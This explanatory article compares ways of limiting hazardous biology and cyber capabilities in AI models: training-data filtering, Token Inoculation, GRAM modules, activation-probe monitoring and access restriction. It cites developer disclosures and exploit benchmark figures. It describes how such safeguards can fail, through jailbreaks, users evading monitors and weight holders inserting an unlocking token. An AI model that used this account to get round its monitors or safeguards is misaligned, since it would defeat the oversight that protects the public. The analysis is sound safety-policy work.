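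The argument for keeping the hazardous knowledge is that a model needs it to refuse based on the answer a question calls for. Without it, the model has to rely on vocabulary, which hazardous questions share with vaccine papers. Researchers tested this by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54). This supports the argument but does not prove it, because the experiment randomized the training answers, not the resulting knowledge, and better training answers could have improved the knowledge and the refusals separately.

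Rathi and Radford's results seem to contradict this, because their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. But their test only required telling medical questions from everyday requests, which a model can do by detecting unfamiliar medical words. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may therefore be able to refuse all questions about it but not to separate the hazardous ones from the benign ones, which a pathogen hazard requires.

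Some of the marked sentences may be harmless, because the marks share a familiar weakness of mean differences. The researchers score each sentence along the difference between the average representations of sentences with "manipulation" keywords and sentences with "clinical" keywords, and ordinary laboratory work probably lies towards the manipulation end.

Token Inoculation also depends on users never getting the weights. Typing the special token into a question did not unlock the answers and made refusals slightly more common. But someone with the weights could put the token where training put it.

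### What developers have disclosed

Some developers of biological models have disclosed both what they did to limit hazardous capabilities and how well it worked. Maiwald and colleagues report that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins from its training data. This made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins and did little harm elsewhere.

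Developers of leading chat models have disclosed less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The remark does not include the method, the size of the effect, any loss of ordinary programming ability, or a comparison with a version trained without those efforts. Opus 4.7 was less capable at cyber tasks than Claude Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so that gap does not show whether the efforts worked. Anthropic later found that Opus 4.8, the successor to Opus 4.7, was somewhat more capable on most cyber tests when both models ran without safeguards.

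For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a weaker measure than reduction. The company "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes any skill the model has at them to general improvements. The account of the training data mentions filtering, but not whether Anthropic filtered out text about cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that the company had also withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8. The table compares how both models and Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model not on general release, performed without safeguards.

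| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets where it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits of those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic says it deliberately produced this gap by avoiding offensive training. That is plausible, since Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 on many tests of general ability. But the two models may differ in other ways, and a fair test would compare two versions of Opus 5 that differ only in cyber training. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and found it about as capable as Mythos 5.

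The comparison with Opus 4.8 is more relevant to removal, because working Firefox exploits rose sixfold in a model with no deliberate cyber training. Finding and exploiting a flaw requires reading code closely and reasoning through many steps, which are the abilities customers pay for. Withholding specialized training may delay such a capability, but it doesn't keep it out of a model that is getting better at programming.

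Anthropic therefore relies on restricting access. A probe reads Opus 5's activations on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them. The safeguards allow users to search for flaws in source code, which helps developers fix their own programs. They block the same search in compiled programs, a method attackers use more. Security professionals can apply to a verification programme that removes some blocks.

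### Comparing the options

| Option | Cost | Benign ability lost | Access for verified users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Little extra compute, but a new training run | Some knowledge near the boundary | Needs a second model, or documents supplied in the prompt |
| Filtering with suppression | A new run with extra steps | About a seventh as much in biology as in medicine, by the loss on test questions | Needs a second model |
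| GRAM | One new run for all combinations, and a slightly larger model | The whole restricted subject, for users without access | The provider switches the module on |
| Token Inoculation | Further training of an existing model | A fifth of virology questions refused in the best-studied model | The provider could insert the special token |
| Restricting access | Monitoring all traffic and verifying users | Harmless requests blocked by mistake | The provider lifts the blocks |

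O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could filter the training data and let verified users' models consult a database of dual-use documents. Their tests support this for looking up facts, because the filtered models could answer questions when given the relevant passage. They did not test troubleshooting an experiment, which takes more than the right passage.

### The case for leaving the capability in

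The best argument for restricting access is that the hazard sometimes comes from the user rather than the knowledge. A security tester and a criminal may send the same request for an exploit and need the same answer. A provider can separate the two uses if it knows who is asking, but an eraser, filter or module cannot, because the text is the same.

Monitoring is also technically easier than removal. A monitor only has to detect the hazard from the model's activations, without changing them. Overlap between the hazardous and benign concepts therefore makes the monitor misjudge some requests but doesn't damage the model's knowledge of virology. The provider can review those mistakes and retrain the monitor within days, whereas correcting a data filter requires training the model again.

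Those mistakes still cause problems. Claude Fable 5 passes some cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic admitted at its release that these safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal", CyberScoop reported. Verification takes time and may exclude students and independent researchers who have good reasons to ask but no institution to vouch for them. Determined users also get past monitors. Rathi and Radford point out that even defences of this kind have failed against jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) that took little effort to find.

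For a hosted model whose hazardous and benign abilities are too entangled to separate, restricting access is usually the better choice if the developer can keep the weights secure. GRAM would strengthen those restrictions if it works at full scale, because a jailbreak cannot reach a module that is switched off. Access controls no longer work once the weights are public, so a developer who plans to release them has to either remove the capability during training, accepting that some neighbouring knowledge will be lost and that the capability will be easy to relearn, or not release the model.
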